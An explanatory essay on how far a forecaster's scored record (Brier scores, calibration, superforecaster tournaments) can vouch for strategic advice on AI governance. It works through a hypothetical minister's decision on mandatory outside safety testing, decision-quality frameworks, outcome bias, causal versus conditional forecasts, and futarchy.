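# Forecasting Skill and Strategic Judgment in Advice on AI Governance

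## What a forecasting record shows and what strategic advice contains

Governments and AI laboratories often turn to forecasters for advice. A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, such as a new model passing a certain test by December or a parliament passing a certain law. Many forecasters also recommend what to do about it. Researchers can measure forecasting skill because the event eventually either happens or does not. Recommending an action takes strategic judgment, which is skill at deciding what to do. It includes framing the problem, generating options, weighing values and acting under uncertainty, and forecasts are only one of its inputs. Advisers on AI governance (the laws, standards and company rules that steer how people build and release AI systems) regularly have to do both, but evidence of their forecasting skill is much easier to get than evidence of their strategic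 judgment.

### The minister's case

A hypothetical minister must decide whether to require an outside safety test before developers release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Her adviser, who might be a person or an AI system, has answered questions about AI progress for several years and has a strong record. The adviser estimates a 10% chance of a serious AI incident within a year if the government does nothing, and recommends adopting the testing rule.

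The adviser has given the minister a number and a piece of advice. The adviser's record was earned by producing numbers and contains nothing resembling the advice, so it is not obvious how much the record should count in the advice's favour.

### Making and scoring a record

A forecasting record begins with a question that will have a clear answer by a fixed date. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a question from a US tournament about whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a vote or otherwise leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. The forecaster answers with a probability and may revise it as news comes in. When the question closes, somebody checks the facts and records a 1 if the event happened and a 0 if it did not.

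The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose the minister's adviser made three forecasts last year. The adviser gave a 90% chance that a laboratory would release its next model by June. It did, so the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The adviser gave a 70% chance that the legislature would pass an AI bill by December. The bill stalled, so the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The adviser gave a 20% chance that any model would reach a set mark on a certain exam by September. None did, so the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The adviser's mean score is 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to everything. The forecast about the bill accounts for nearly all of the adviser's error.

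Published scores are often twice as large because the US tournaments added the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no", which gives a scale from 0 to 2. Halving a tournament score converts it to the simpler scale from 0 to 1, where a 90% forecast scores 0.01 instead of 0.02 if the event happens, and 0.81 instead of 1.62 if it does not.

The Brier score has a useful property that statisticians call being strictly proper: as Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, put it, the rule gives forecasters an incentive to report what they truly believe. The algebra is short. If the adviser believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*, the score the adviser should expect is

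p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what the adviser announces, and (q − p)² is zero only when the announcement matches the belief. An adviser who believes 10% and says 10% expects a score of 0.09. Saying 30% to alarm the minister raises that to 0.13, but the adviser faces no such penalty for overselling a recommendation.

The same formula shows that the scoring rule hardly distinguishes between low probabilities, which is a weakness when the danger is rare. An adviser who believes the probability is 10% but announces 2% adds only about 0.006 to the expected score, though the minister might well act differently on 2% than on 10%.

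Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, so events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Checking it takes many forecasts. Suppose an adviser has made 100. Of 40 events given 10%, 4 happened; of 30 given 70%, 21 happened; and of 30 given 90%, 27 happened. The adviser is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.126. A forecaster who knew only that 52 of the 100 events would happen, and answered 52% every time, would also be perfectly calibrated, but would have a worse Brier score of about 0.25 because they could not tell one event from another. Researchers call this missing ability resolution. A good score needs both, so an adviser who reports only calibration has not shown that they can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

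Real forecasters fall short of that invented record. In the US tournament, Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters were well calibrated overall but least so at extreme probabilities. Early in a question's forecasting period, forecasters who said they were 100% sure were right only about 70% of the time.

A single forecast carries very little information about skill. In September 2011, a forecasting question opened on whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, roughly the rate of such confrontations over a four-month period, and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 0.72 on the question after halving, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone, though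 it is hard to see what the teams should have done differently.

The minister's 10% has the same problem. The adviser scores 0.81 if an incident occurs and 0.01 if none does, but neither result shows whether 10% was the right number. Even ten such forecasts would not be enough. If the events are independent and each has a 10% chance of happening, there is about a 35% chance that none of them will. If each has a 20% chance, there is still about an 11% chance that none will.

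### The tournaments of 2011 to 2015

Much of the evidence that forecasting is a skill comes from four yearly tournaments run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community. The National Academy of Sciences had urged the intelligence agencies to track the accuracy of their analysts' forecasts, and IARPA responded with a competition between five university-based groups. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, won. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project's thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events, ranging from pandemics to changes of national leader.

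At the end of each year, the Good Judgment Project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and put them in elite teams for the next year. The first group was 60 people in five teams of 12. Many experts expected this to fail, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that some predicted the winners had been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average. They did not fall back. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next and that the year-to-year correlation in accuracy across all forecasters was 0.65, which is more consistency than luck alone would produce.

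It is harder to say how much of this was talent, because the project changed the superforecasters' working conditions when it selected them. They had better colleagues and worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams. A strong record therefore partly reflects effort, and an adviser who gives the minister one number in one meeting may not have put in that effort.

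Forecasts also became more accurate as questions neared their close. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters' average score was 0.125 (after halving) in the first week and 0.035 in the last, when the answer was often nearly clear. Ordinary trained teams went from 0.20 to 0.08, so the superforecasters were ahead in both weeks. An average over a question's whole life therefore overstates a forecaster's accuracy for a client who needs the answer at the start, and the minister needs hers a year ahead. Applying the record to AI is also a stretch. Kokotajlo notes that the questions were mostly geopolitical, looked between a month and a year ahead, and came from a range where a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A 10% chance of a serious AI incident within twelve months is at the edge of both the time range and the probability range.

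The tournaments scored how closely forecasters' probabilities matched events. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) took up the separate question of whether superforecasters also do better on other kinds of judgment task. Tetlock and colleagues had larger hopes for the scoring method. They argue that most policy disputes rest on conflicting predictions, for example about what will happen if a central bank raises rates, and that scoring these predictions would force the side that keeps losing to admit its mistakes or explain them away. That seems right for disputes that are about what will happen. But two advisers could both give the minister a probability of 10%, earn identical scores for a decade, and still disagree about the testing rule.

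### What goes into a good decision

Decision analysts have a standard list of what those two advisers might be disagreeing about. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016) breaks every decision into six elements and requires quality in each. The frame states what the decision is about. Alternatives are what the decider can do, information is what the decider knows or believes but cannot control, and values are what the decider wants. Reasoning combines these into a choice, and commitment turns the choice into action.

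| Requirement | In the minister's case | Does a forecasting score touch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate frame | Whether the problem is unsafe releases, or something wider | No. Whoever writes a forecasting question supplies its frame |
| Creative alternatives | The testing rule and whatever else she could do | No |
| Relevant and reliable information | The 10%, what outside tests can detect, what delay would cost | Yes, for events like those in the record |
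| Clear values and trade-offs | How much delay to useful products a given gain in safety is worth | No |
| Sound reasoning | The route from all of this to "adopt the rule" | In part |
| Commitment to action | A law, a budget, testers, enforcement | No |

A good Brier score over hundreds of questions is very unlikely to be luck, so it is evidence that the adviser reasons well from facts to probabilities. But in the entry for reasoning, Spetzler and his co-authors mean the later step from probabilities and values to a choice, which tournament questions do not test.

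Even the "yes" is only partial, because the 10% describes a year in which the government does nothing. To recommend the rule, the adviser also needs a view about what it would change, and a record built on questions about AI progress may include no forecasts about the effects of rules.

The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that relies on the experience of transportation officials, uses a different list but supports much the same division. Its criteria for a good decision are competence about facts, competence about values, practicality and adaptability. A forecasting score is mainly evidence of competence about facts. It is also some evidence of adaptability, since the best forecasters change their minds often, but revising a forecast is much easier than revising a law.

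Good forecasters may also be good at the other requirements. Both lists are practitioners' checklists, and neither shows that people have six (or four) unrelated abilities. The adviser may be excellent at framing, but the minister couldn't tell that from the Brier score.

### What makes a question strategic

In *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2013), Eric Van den Steen, an economist at Harvard Business School, defines strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices." This gives "strategic" in "strategic advice" a more exact meaning than "important". He has business in mind, but he says that a health agency facing an epidemic needs a strategy in the same sense.

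His model has a group of people working on a common project, each making one choice and each knowing little about the others' choices. The project's payoff is

Π = Σ αₖIₖ + Σ γₖₗIₖₗ.

Here αₖ is the value of getting choice *k* right by itself, and γₖₗ is the value of making choices *k* and *l* fit together. Each *I* is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. A strategist can investigate some of the choices, at a cost, and announce a few of them before the others decide.

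In a made-up example, the ministry picks which dangers the tests should cover, and the testing body picks which specialists to hire. Getting either choice right in isolation is worth 1, and getting them to match is worth 3. If both sides do what looks best locally and the choices don't match, the total is 2. If the ministry announces its choice first and the testing body gives up its own favourite to hire specialists who suit, the total is 4. The gain comes entirely from one choice guiding the other. A strategy in this sense can also be very short. In one of Van den Steen's examples, with 1,000 choices that all interact equally, the strategist investigates at most six or seven of them, even when investigating is free.

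In the model, a choice is more strategic when people are unsure beforehand which way it will go, when it interacts strongly with many other choices, and when it lasts. The testing rule ranks high on all three. Developers cannot safely guess whether the government will require outside tests. The answer would affect their release schedules, the hiring of testers, the budget of whichever agency oversees them, and perhaps the plans of other governments. A statute also stays in force for years.

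"AI should be safe" lacks the first feature because everyone expects a government to say it, so it guides nobody. Van den Steen similarly finds that "maximize shareholder value" is a poor strategic choice for a firm. A list of specific tests that models must pass would not last long if officials had to rewrite it for every generation of models.

In Van den Steen's model, an irreversible choice always makes having a strategy more valuable and makes the choices that interact with it more strategic, though it isn't necessarily more strategic itself. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, is nearly irreversible once people have downloaded them. By Van den Steen's reasoning, that strengthens the case for settling the testing rule early, because the rule directly affects a step that developers can't take back.

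The model fits government imperfectly. In the model, each participant wants their own part of a shared project to succeed, but a laboratory may want the testing rule to fail. The abstract of the later journal version of *A Formal Theory of Strategy* widens the definition to choices that guide "(or force)" the others, which is closer to what a law does. The definition also doesn't address whether the project is worth pursuing. Even so, it describes a skill that forecasting tournaments don't measure. A strategist has to work out which few choices, among hundreds, the rest will depend on, while a tournament forecaster answers a list of questions supplied by others.

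A record can still help a strategist indirectly, by getting people to listen. Gans, in *AI as strategist*, extends Van den Steen's framework to a hypothetical AI that advises or runs a firm, and argues that an announced strategy coordinates people only if they find it credible. One way for an AI to earn credibility is through a documented history of successes. Gans expects this to work best where data are plentiful and results are easy to verify, as in stocking a shop, and less well where data are scarce and results are hard to verify. The testing rule looks more like the latter. The risk for the minister is that officials may support the recommendation because of a record the adviser earned on other questions.

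### Good decisions that turn out badly

The minister can't score recommendations the way tournaments score forecasts, by waiting to see what happens. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a case that shows why. A 55-year-old man had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician went ahead with the operation, and the man died.

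The physician knew the odds and made a good decision. Even if only patients who survive surgery gain the extra five years, operating gives an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years of life, compared with 10 without it, before counting the relief from pain.

Baron and Hershey gave 20 undergraduates this case and a version in which the operation succeeded, and asked them to rate the quality of the physician's thinking from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician made the same decision with the same information. The study was small, and across all its matched pairs of cases the students gave equal ratings nearly half the time. When the ratings differed, they were mostly higher for the case with the better outcome. Participants in the paper's experiments who were asked about it agreed that outcomes should not count.

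The minister should expect the same treatment. If she rejects the rule and the year passes without an incident, that is poor evidence that she was right, since the adviser's own figure puts the chance of that at nine in ten. If she adopts the rule and an incident happens anyway, her critics will call the rule a failure, though she may have made the best choice available. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who held that judging a decision must depend "on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome", and the adviser's record is relevant to the odds.

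Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes have some value as evidence. They can reveal something about what the decider knew when nobody else can see it, and over a run of similar cases they help to correct the probabilities. Forecasting records depend on such runs, since a few unlucky questions make little difference among hundreds. But the minister will decide on a testing rule only once or twice in her career, and she will never see what would have followed the other choice. Judging whether her adviser gave her good advice therefore requires examining the advice itself, as it stood when it was given.

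## Whether good judgment is just good prediction

One objection is that good judgment is just good prediction. Examining a piece of advice means asking whether following it would turn out well, and the answer is a prediction. If the objection is right, an adviser with an excellent forecasting record has already shown the minister most of what she needs to see.

In 2020, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, debated whether good judgment is just good prediction. The debate began with *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*, an article by Benjamin Todd for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd defines judgment as the ability to "weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions". He treats strategic thinking (picking priorities and building a plan around them) as a separate ability, and says that good decisions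 require both. Most of his advice on improving judgment is about forecasting because he thinks the evidence is best there. In one randomised trial, for example, a forecasting course improved accuracy by around 10%. Todd considers forecasting and judgment very closely related, but says judgment also includes picking the right questions.

One reader of the article rejected even that exception, and argued that apart from ultimate values, judgment is prediction.

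### The argument

The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Actions are good or bad solely because of their consequences.
2. Among people who want the same things, whoever predicts consequences better will therefore choose better, other things being equal.
3. The skills that look separate from forecasting, such as choosing the right question or deciding which errors to risk, are really forecasting too.
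4. So everything in judgment except ultimate values is prediction.

A standard formula from decision theory shows the appeal. The expected value of an action *a* is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the minister takes the action, and V(*o*) is how good that outcome would be. Once she has settled her values and listed her possible actions, the probabilities are all that is left to get right.

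Good forecasters already break a hard question into smaller ones that they can estimate. The reader's third premise, and the boldest, is that choosing what to ask in the first place is the same skill at a higher level. Suppose the minister's adviser has a month to study one of two questions. The first is which laboratory will release the next frontier model. The minister would adopt the testing rule whatever the answer, so studying this question wouldn't help her decide. The second is whether outside testers can detect dangerous capabilities. The adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that the study will show they can't, in which case the minister would drop the rule and save $10 million. Studying the second question is therefore worth 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million, and the adviser needed the 30% forecast to calculate that.

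The premise is weaker when applied to errors, because missing a catastrophe is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Even if a competent forecaster would plan for this, as the reader replies, the extra weight on catastrophe comes from V(*o*), which belongs to values and is not part of the Brier score. If the true probability of a serious incident is 10%, forecasts of 0% and 20% both add 0.01 to the expected score, though the first could leave the country unprepared.

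### Rights and legitimacy

The first premise is a moral theory, consequentialism, which many people reject. Suppose the minister could get her testing rule by asking parliament or by stretching an emergency power, and the adviser predicts the same effects on safety and industry either way. Someone who thinks parliament has a right to decide will object to the emergency power however accurate the forecast is.

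A consequentialist might reply that abusing the power would damage trust in government, which is a prediction. It often would, but on this view the objection to the abuse disappears if nobody finds out. The consequentialist could instead count the abuse itself as a bad outcome. That makes it part of V(*o*), and the argument exempted values from the start. The conclusion survives but covers less, because every reason that isn't a prediction is now counted as a value.

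Legitimacy also affects what a minister needs from advice. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the opening essay of a journal issue on AI and business strategy, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that organisations that require an explanation for a recommendation often do so for accountability or legitimacy rather than better results. A minister who has to defend a law in public must give reasons for it, and her adviser's low Brier score isn't enough.

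### Options nobody has thought of

The second premise holds only "other things being equal", and one of those things is the list of possible actions. The formula ranks only the actions already on that list. Suppose doing nothing is worth 3 to the minister and the testing rule is worth 4. An adviser who predicts perfectly recommends the rule, which gets her 4. A second adviser thinks of another option, worth 9, but forecasts so poorly that they recommend it only half the time and the rule otherwise. The second adviser's recommendations get her 6.5 on average.

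People do use prediction to search for options, as a defender of the argument can point out, because they have to guess where they are likely to find good ones. But an adviser can correctly predict that a better option exists without knowing what it is.

People can also make some good decisions with very little forecasting. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2020), in *Good judgement and its components*, divides judgment into understanding of the world, which helps with prediction, and heuristics, or rules of thumb. An official who follows the rule "prefer the step you can reverse" may choose well without estimating anything. The rule presumably relies on a prediction that reversible steps tend to turn out better, but whoever worked out the rule made that prediction, so the official's forecasting record wouldn't show it.

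A good plan can also make accuracy matter less. Todd's example is a backup plan, which limits the damage if a judgment is wrong. If the minister writes a one-year review into the law, less depends on whether the adviser's 10% estimate was right.

### Narrow and broad prediction

The argument works only if "prediction" means broad prediction, which is estimating the probability of every outcome the minister cares about under every action she might take. But the adviser's record is evidence of narrow prediction, which is answering set questions like those in the tournaments, mostly about events the adviser doesn't influence.

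Csaszar and colleagues describe four levels of strategic reasoning, extending a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The levels show how much the two kinds of prediction differ.

| Level | Question | In the minister's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if X continues? | Will there be a serious incident within a year if the government does nothing? |
| 2 | What happens if we do X? | What would follow from tightening a reporting duty that developers already have? |
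| 3 | What would happen if we did Y instead? | What would follow from borrowing the approval system for new medicines? |
| 4 | What model would make Z possible? | What arrangement, perhaps one that no government has tried, would make releases safe? |

The adviser earned the record at the first level, but the recommendation belongs at the second or third. Even the step from the first level to the second is large. Csaszar and colleagues use an example from Pearl, in which shoppers who buy toothpaste are also likely to buy floss. A shop could use this to predict its floss sales quite well and still not know whether moving the floss next to the toothpaste would increase those sales.

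The reader who made the original argument accepts much of this. The reader thinks that judgment is mostly forecasting what your own action would change, and that nobody can calibrate those forecasts as well as tournament forecasts, because what matters is the difference between the chosen action and the best alternative. The reader insists that this is still forecasting, which seems a fair use of the word. But the minister was hoping to rely on a scored record, and the forecasts she most needs are the hardest to score.

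### How much of judgment is forecasting?

Linch (2020) asked other effective altruists, *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?* One respondent guessed that forecasting is about 1% of good judgment, depending on how broadly one defines it, and listed nearly 40 components, including setting an agenda, brainstorming, knowing whom to trust and knowing how much effort a decision deserves. Linch answered that many of them were forecasting. Todd thought that many belonged under headings such as intelligence or strategy rather than judgment.

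The 1% figure is not a measurement, and most of this disagreement is about definitions. A broad enough definition of forecasting would include nearly everything on the list, but it wouldn't change what the adviser's Brier score measured.

Another reply was that forecasts are about possible future events, so they leave out fundamental questions about ethics or consciousness. Someone could forecast what experts will eventually conclude, but the experts might be wrong. A further reply was based on economists' distinction between prediction and judgment, in which "judgment" means weighing up what the possible results are worth.

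Linch's own answer is more useful than the 1%. *Collection of definitions of "good judgement"* lists it alongside Todd's and Cotton-Barratt's. Linch divides judgment into forming good enough models of the world and making good decisions based on them, and thinks that forecasting is directly relevant only to the models. Even there it is incomplete, because a forecaster could have the best Brier score in the world on questions that are no use to anyone.

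Linch also observes that in science and start-ups, being right where others are wrong is often more important than being right about everything others are right about. An average score gives little credit for this. Suppose everyone else gives an event a 5% chance, the adviser gives it 60%, and it happens. The adviser scores 0.16 on that question and the others score about 0.90. Over 100 questions, that difference gives the adviser an advantage of only about 0.007 in the average score, though that one answer might matter more to a client than the other 99 together.

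### Theories that run ahead of the data

Some strategy researchers think decisions of this kind matter most. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that prediction from existing data cannot produce the beliefs behind a really new strategy. Those beliefs go beyond the evidence or even contradict it, and to act on them, people need a theory of what causes what.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that human flight was impossible. In 1903, after a public attempt by the inventor Samuel Langley failed, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure. They had studied why each earlier attempt failed, and they divided flight into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering.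 Their theory led them to collect data that nobody else had. They built a wind tunnel to test the lift of different wing shapes, and found that some of the figures they had taken from the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal overstated how much lift a wing would give.

This is a good account of what the Wrights did that a forecaster would not have done, but it is a weaker case against the forecasters. Someone in 1901 who gave powered flight a 2% chance by the end of 1903 may have been sensible, and the Wrights may have been sensible to try anyway. As Todd says, a contrarian bet can be worth making if the upside is much bigger than the downside. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the case opportunistically, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are delusions and which are ahead of their time. This difficulty is a serious problem for the minister, who will hear many confident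 theories about AI risk and can't test most of them by experiment.

The Wrights' theory also helped them predict things, such as which wing would produce more lift. Felin and Holweg allow that theories have this "predictive" function, and object only to treating it as data-driven prediction. Their argument therefore counts against narrow prediction but hardly against broad prediction.

Their critics defend prediction more directly. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate in the same journal issue as the essay on the four levels, includes a reply by Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan. He defines strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value, which he says requires being able to predict which actions will work out better. This is very close to the effective altruist's argument. Csaszar answers Felin and Holweg that humans,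 too, learn only from past experience, and that a machine could reach new ideas by searching far more combinations than a person can. Karim Lakhani of Harvard adds that the Wrights built on 30 years of other people's research. He says an AI strategist should be compared with real experts rather than perfect causal reasoners, and mentions a study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities.

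Felin's best evidence in the debate is Bonelli's 2025 study of venture capitalists. Investors who adopted data-driven tools became better at spotting the kinds of company that had succeeded before, but less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, major successes. They got better at a narrow kind of prediction but made worse choices where the most was at stake. The study is about investors and their software, so it doesn't show that a human forecaster with a strong record would make the same mistake. But a serious AI incident might also look unlike anything in the data, so the minister has reason to ask whether her adviser's methods would detect it.

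Much of this dispute is about what AI can do, and claims that Felin and Holweg made about the language models of 2024 may not hold for later ones. The difficulty with records applies to both human and AI advisers. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, takes a middle position. She thinks language models predict well when data are stable and indicators are clear, but she doubts that anyone knows what a set of correct answers to learn from would look like for big decisions that depend on innovation. Csaszar, a leading defender of strategy as foresight, largely agrees about the present. He says that strategy has mostly remained a field in which nobody can verify performance, and he wants researchers to build tests for it, such as predicting how share prices will react to strategic announcements.

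### What survives

The argument does show that if the minister judges actions by their consequences, has settled her values and has good options in front of her, better broad prediction will give her better choices on average. She can apply this by breaking a recommendation into claims that could turn out to be false. An adviser who recommends the testing rule presumably believes that outside testers would catch some dangerous models and that developers wouldn't simply release them from another country. She can ask the adviser for a probability on each.

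She can't infer good judgment from her adviser's forecasting record in the same way. In the argument "Judgment is prediction, and my adviser is good at prediction, so my adviser has good judgment", "prediction" has a broad meaning in the first premise and a narrow one in the second. Similarly, chemistry reduces to physics in principle, but high marks in mechanics don't show that someone would be a good pharmacist.

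A forecaster's record might still be a sign of wider ability. Todd expects that people who get better at forecasting will probably improve their general judgment too, and he may be right. But this is a claim about which skills go together in people, so it has to be tested on people rather than settled by a definition of judgment.

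## Predicting events and predicting what a policy would change

The adviser's 10% is the chance of a serious AI incident within a year if the government does nothing. The testing rule is nearly useless if it would lower that chance to 9.9%, but it may be extremely valuable if it would lower it to 2%. Most scored questions are only about what will happen, so an adviser can have an excellent record without ever having forecast what difference a policy would make.

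IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on the British government's response to COVID-19. According to Story, Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, said that some of the most useful material he received explained what was going on, rather than forecasting what would happen, and helped people think about their options and the likely consequences.

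### Three probabilities

Let *O* be a serious AI incident within a year and *R* the adoption of the testing rule. Three different numbers could all pass for "the risk":

- P(*O*) is the probability of an incident, allowing for the chance that the government adopts the rule and the chance that it doesn't.
- P(*O* | *R*) is the probability of an incident given that the government adopts the rule, for whatever reason. This is a conditional forecast.
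- P(*O* | do(*R*)) is the probability of an incident if somebody imposed the rule, regardless of the circumstances that would normally lead a government to adopt it.

The policy effect compares imposing the rule with withholding it:

P(*O* | do(*R*)) − P(*O* | do(not *R*)).

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of vitamin D are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death slightly at most.

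### Rule A and rule B

Suppose the minister can pass only one of two rules. Rule A cuts the chance of one harm from 60% to 58%. Rule B cuts the chance of an equally bad harm from 10% to 4%. Over 100 such decisions, A would prevent two harms and B would prevent six.

A forecaster who is exactly right about the 60% and the 10% still can't say that B prevents three times as much. The forecasts and their score would be the same if B did nothing. The forecasts might even mislead the minister, because the 60% danger looks like the one to deal with first.

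A worse forecaster could give better advice. Suppose a second adviser puts the chances of the two harms at 75% and 5%, both wrong, but knows that A removes a thirtieth of the first risk and B removes three-fifths of the second. This adviser expects A to cut the first risk by 2.5 percentage points and B to cut the second by 3, so correctly recommends B.

### A law passed because danger is rising

The minister could instead ask for a conditional forecast of how likely an incident is if the country adopts the rule, but the answer can be misleading about whether the rule raises or lowers the risk.

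Imagine 100 countries like hers. In 25 of them danger is rising, and officials know this from confidential reports that outside forecasters don't have. The other 75 are calm. The testing rule halves the risk in any country that adopts it, but governments that know danger is rising are much more likely to do so.

| | Danger rising | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that adopt the rule | 20 | 5 |
| Countries that don't | 5 | 70 |
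| Risk of an incident without the rule | 28% | 4% |
| Risk of an incident with the rule | 14% | 2% |

If all 100 countries had to adopt the rule, the incident rate would be 5%, and if none could, it would be 10%, so the rule halves the rate. But the conditional forecasts make it appear to roughly double the rate. Among the 25 countries that adopt the rule, the expected number of incidents is 20 × 0.14 + 5 × 0.02 = 2.9, a rate of 11.6%. Among the 75 that don't, it is 5 × 0.28 + 70 × 0.04 = 4.2, a rate of 5.6%.

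The adviser's phrase "if the government does nothing" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean the rate among governments that choose to do nothing, which is 5.6%, or the rate if every government did nothing, which is 10%. The minister needs the 10% rate for the comparison.

Scoring makes this worse. An adviser who says 11.6% for the countries with the rule will be perfectly calibrated, but saying 5%, the right answer to the minister's question, worsens their expected Brier score by about 0.004.

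The problem disappears if the adviser learns what the officials know. Where danger is rising, the conditional forecasts are 28% without the rule and 14% with it, and the difference between them is the rule's true effect there. So the minister should share her confidential reports, where she can, before she asks for a forecast.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wants governments to choose policies using conditional forecasts, a system he calls futarchy. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013), he describes how voters would express what they want through elected representatives, who would oversee the measurement of national welfare. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise that welfare.

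For the testing rule, the government could open two markets in a contract that pays $1 if a serious incident happens within a year. Bets in one market count only if the government adopts the rule, and bets in the other count only if it doesn't. Everyone in the market that doesn't count gets their money back. Prices of 5 cents with the rule and 10 cents without it would seem to show that the rule halves the danger. (Futarchy proper would use a broad measure of welfare instead of a single harm.)

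In the 100 imaginary countries, though, well-informed bettors would settle on prices of 11.6 cents and 5.6 cents, and a minister who read those prices as advice would reject the rule. This illustrates Dynomight's objection that conditional markets measure which outcomes accompany a decision, when the minister needs to know what the decision causes.

Letting the prices make the decision would stop officials' secrets from mattering, but Dynomight argues that the prices could still favour the worse option, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People bet on heads for both coins, and the organisers flip whichever has the higher price at the close and refund bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a bettor should pay more for coin B. If B is the heads coin, the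 bettor wins. If it is the tails coin, other people may find out before the close, in which case its price will collapse and the bettor will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey, one of Dynomight's readers, ran this as a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Until then, bettors priced B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were correct by the close.

Hanson had written about this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, long before. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* accepts that the coin prices mislead, but says the problem arises when new information arrives after people set prices and before somebody decides. To avoid this, Hanson proposes that the government announce when it will decide and let people with inside knowledge trade beforehand. If it doesn't know when it will decide, it can hold a market just before each possible date, with "wait"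 as one of the options. *Decision Selection Bias* also argues that the bias rarely reverses the advice.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later essay, disputes this. Its author imagines a market deciding on a bailout before a possible economic crisis. Each trader knows a little about the economy and would take approval of the bailout as a sign that the others expect a crisis. Traders therefore predict lower welfare if the bailout is approved, even if they all believe bailouts help. The same could happen with the testing rule if traders took its adoption as a sign of danger. The size of the problem depends on how much traders still have to learn from one another when the market closes. If closing prices already reflect everything they know, they learn nothing new from adoption.

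The evidence from real organisations is thin. The essay cites Ford, whose staff in the mid-2000s bet on how much customers would like car features if Ford tested them. Features that traded at low and middling prices did worse than those prices implied, perhaps because staff assumed any feature worth testing must have some merit. But some of the markets covered features that Ford never showed to customers, which could also explain the result.

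### Deciding by lot

Randomising some decisions breaks the link between danger and adoption, because a lottery's result doesn't depend on whether danger is rising. It also gives forecasters a reason to be honest about options that the government will probably reject. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if the option with the best forecast is always chosen, no scoring rule can guarantee that truthful forecasts are rewarded.

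*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a way to bet on whether scientific findings would hold up if somebody repeated the study. Each study has, say, a 5% chance of being repeated, and the organisers multiply payoffs by 20 if it is. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, traders can expect the same return as if researchers repeated every study, so they have no reason to neglect any study.

Repeating a study at random does little harm, but choosing laws at random might do more. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the decision maker must sometimes pick an option that is worse according to the forecasts. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise accept, which he thinks would do much less harm than adopting changes at random. If the testing rule would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, a 5% chance of rejecting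 it adds 0.25 percentage points to the risk on average. The increase is small, but after an incident the minister would have a hard time telling parliament that a lottery had blocked the rule.

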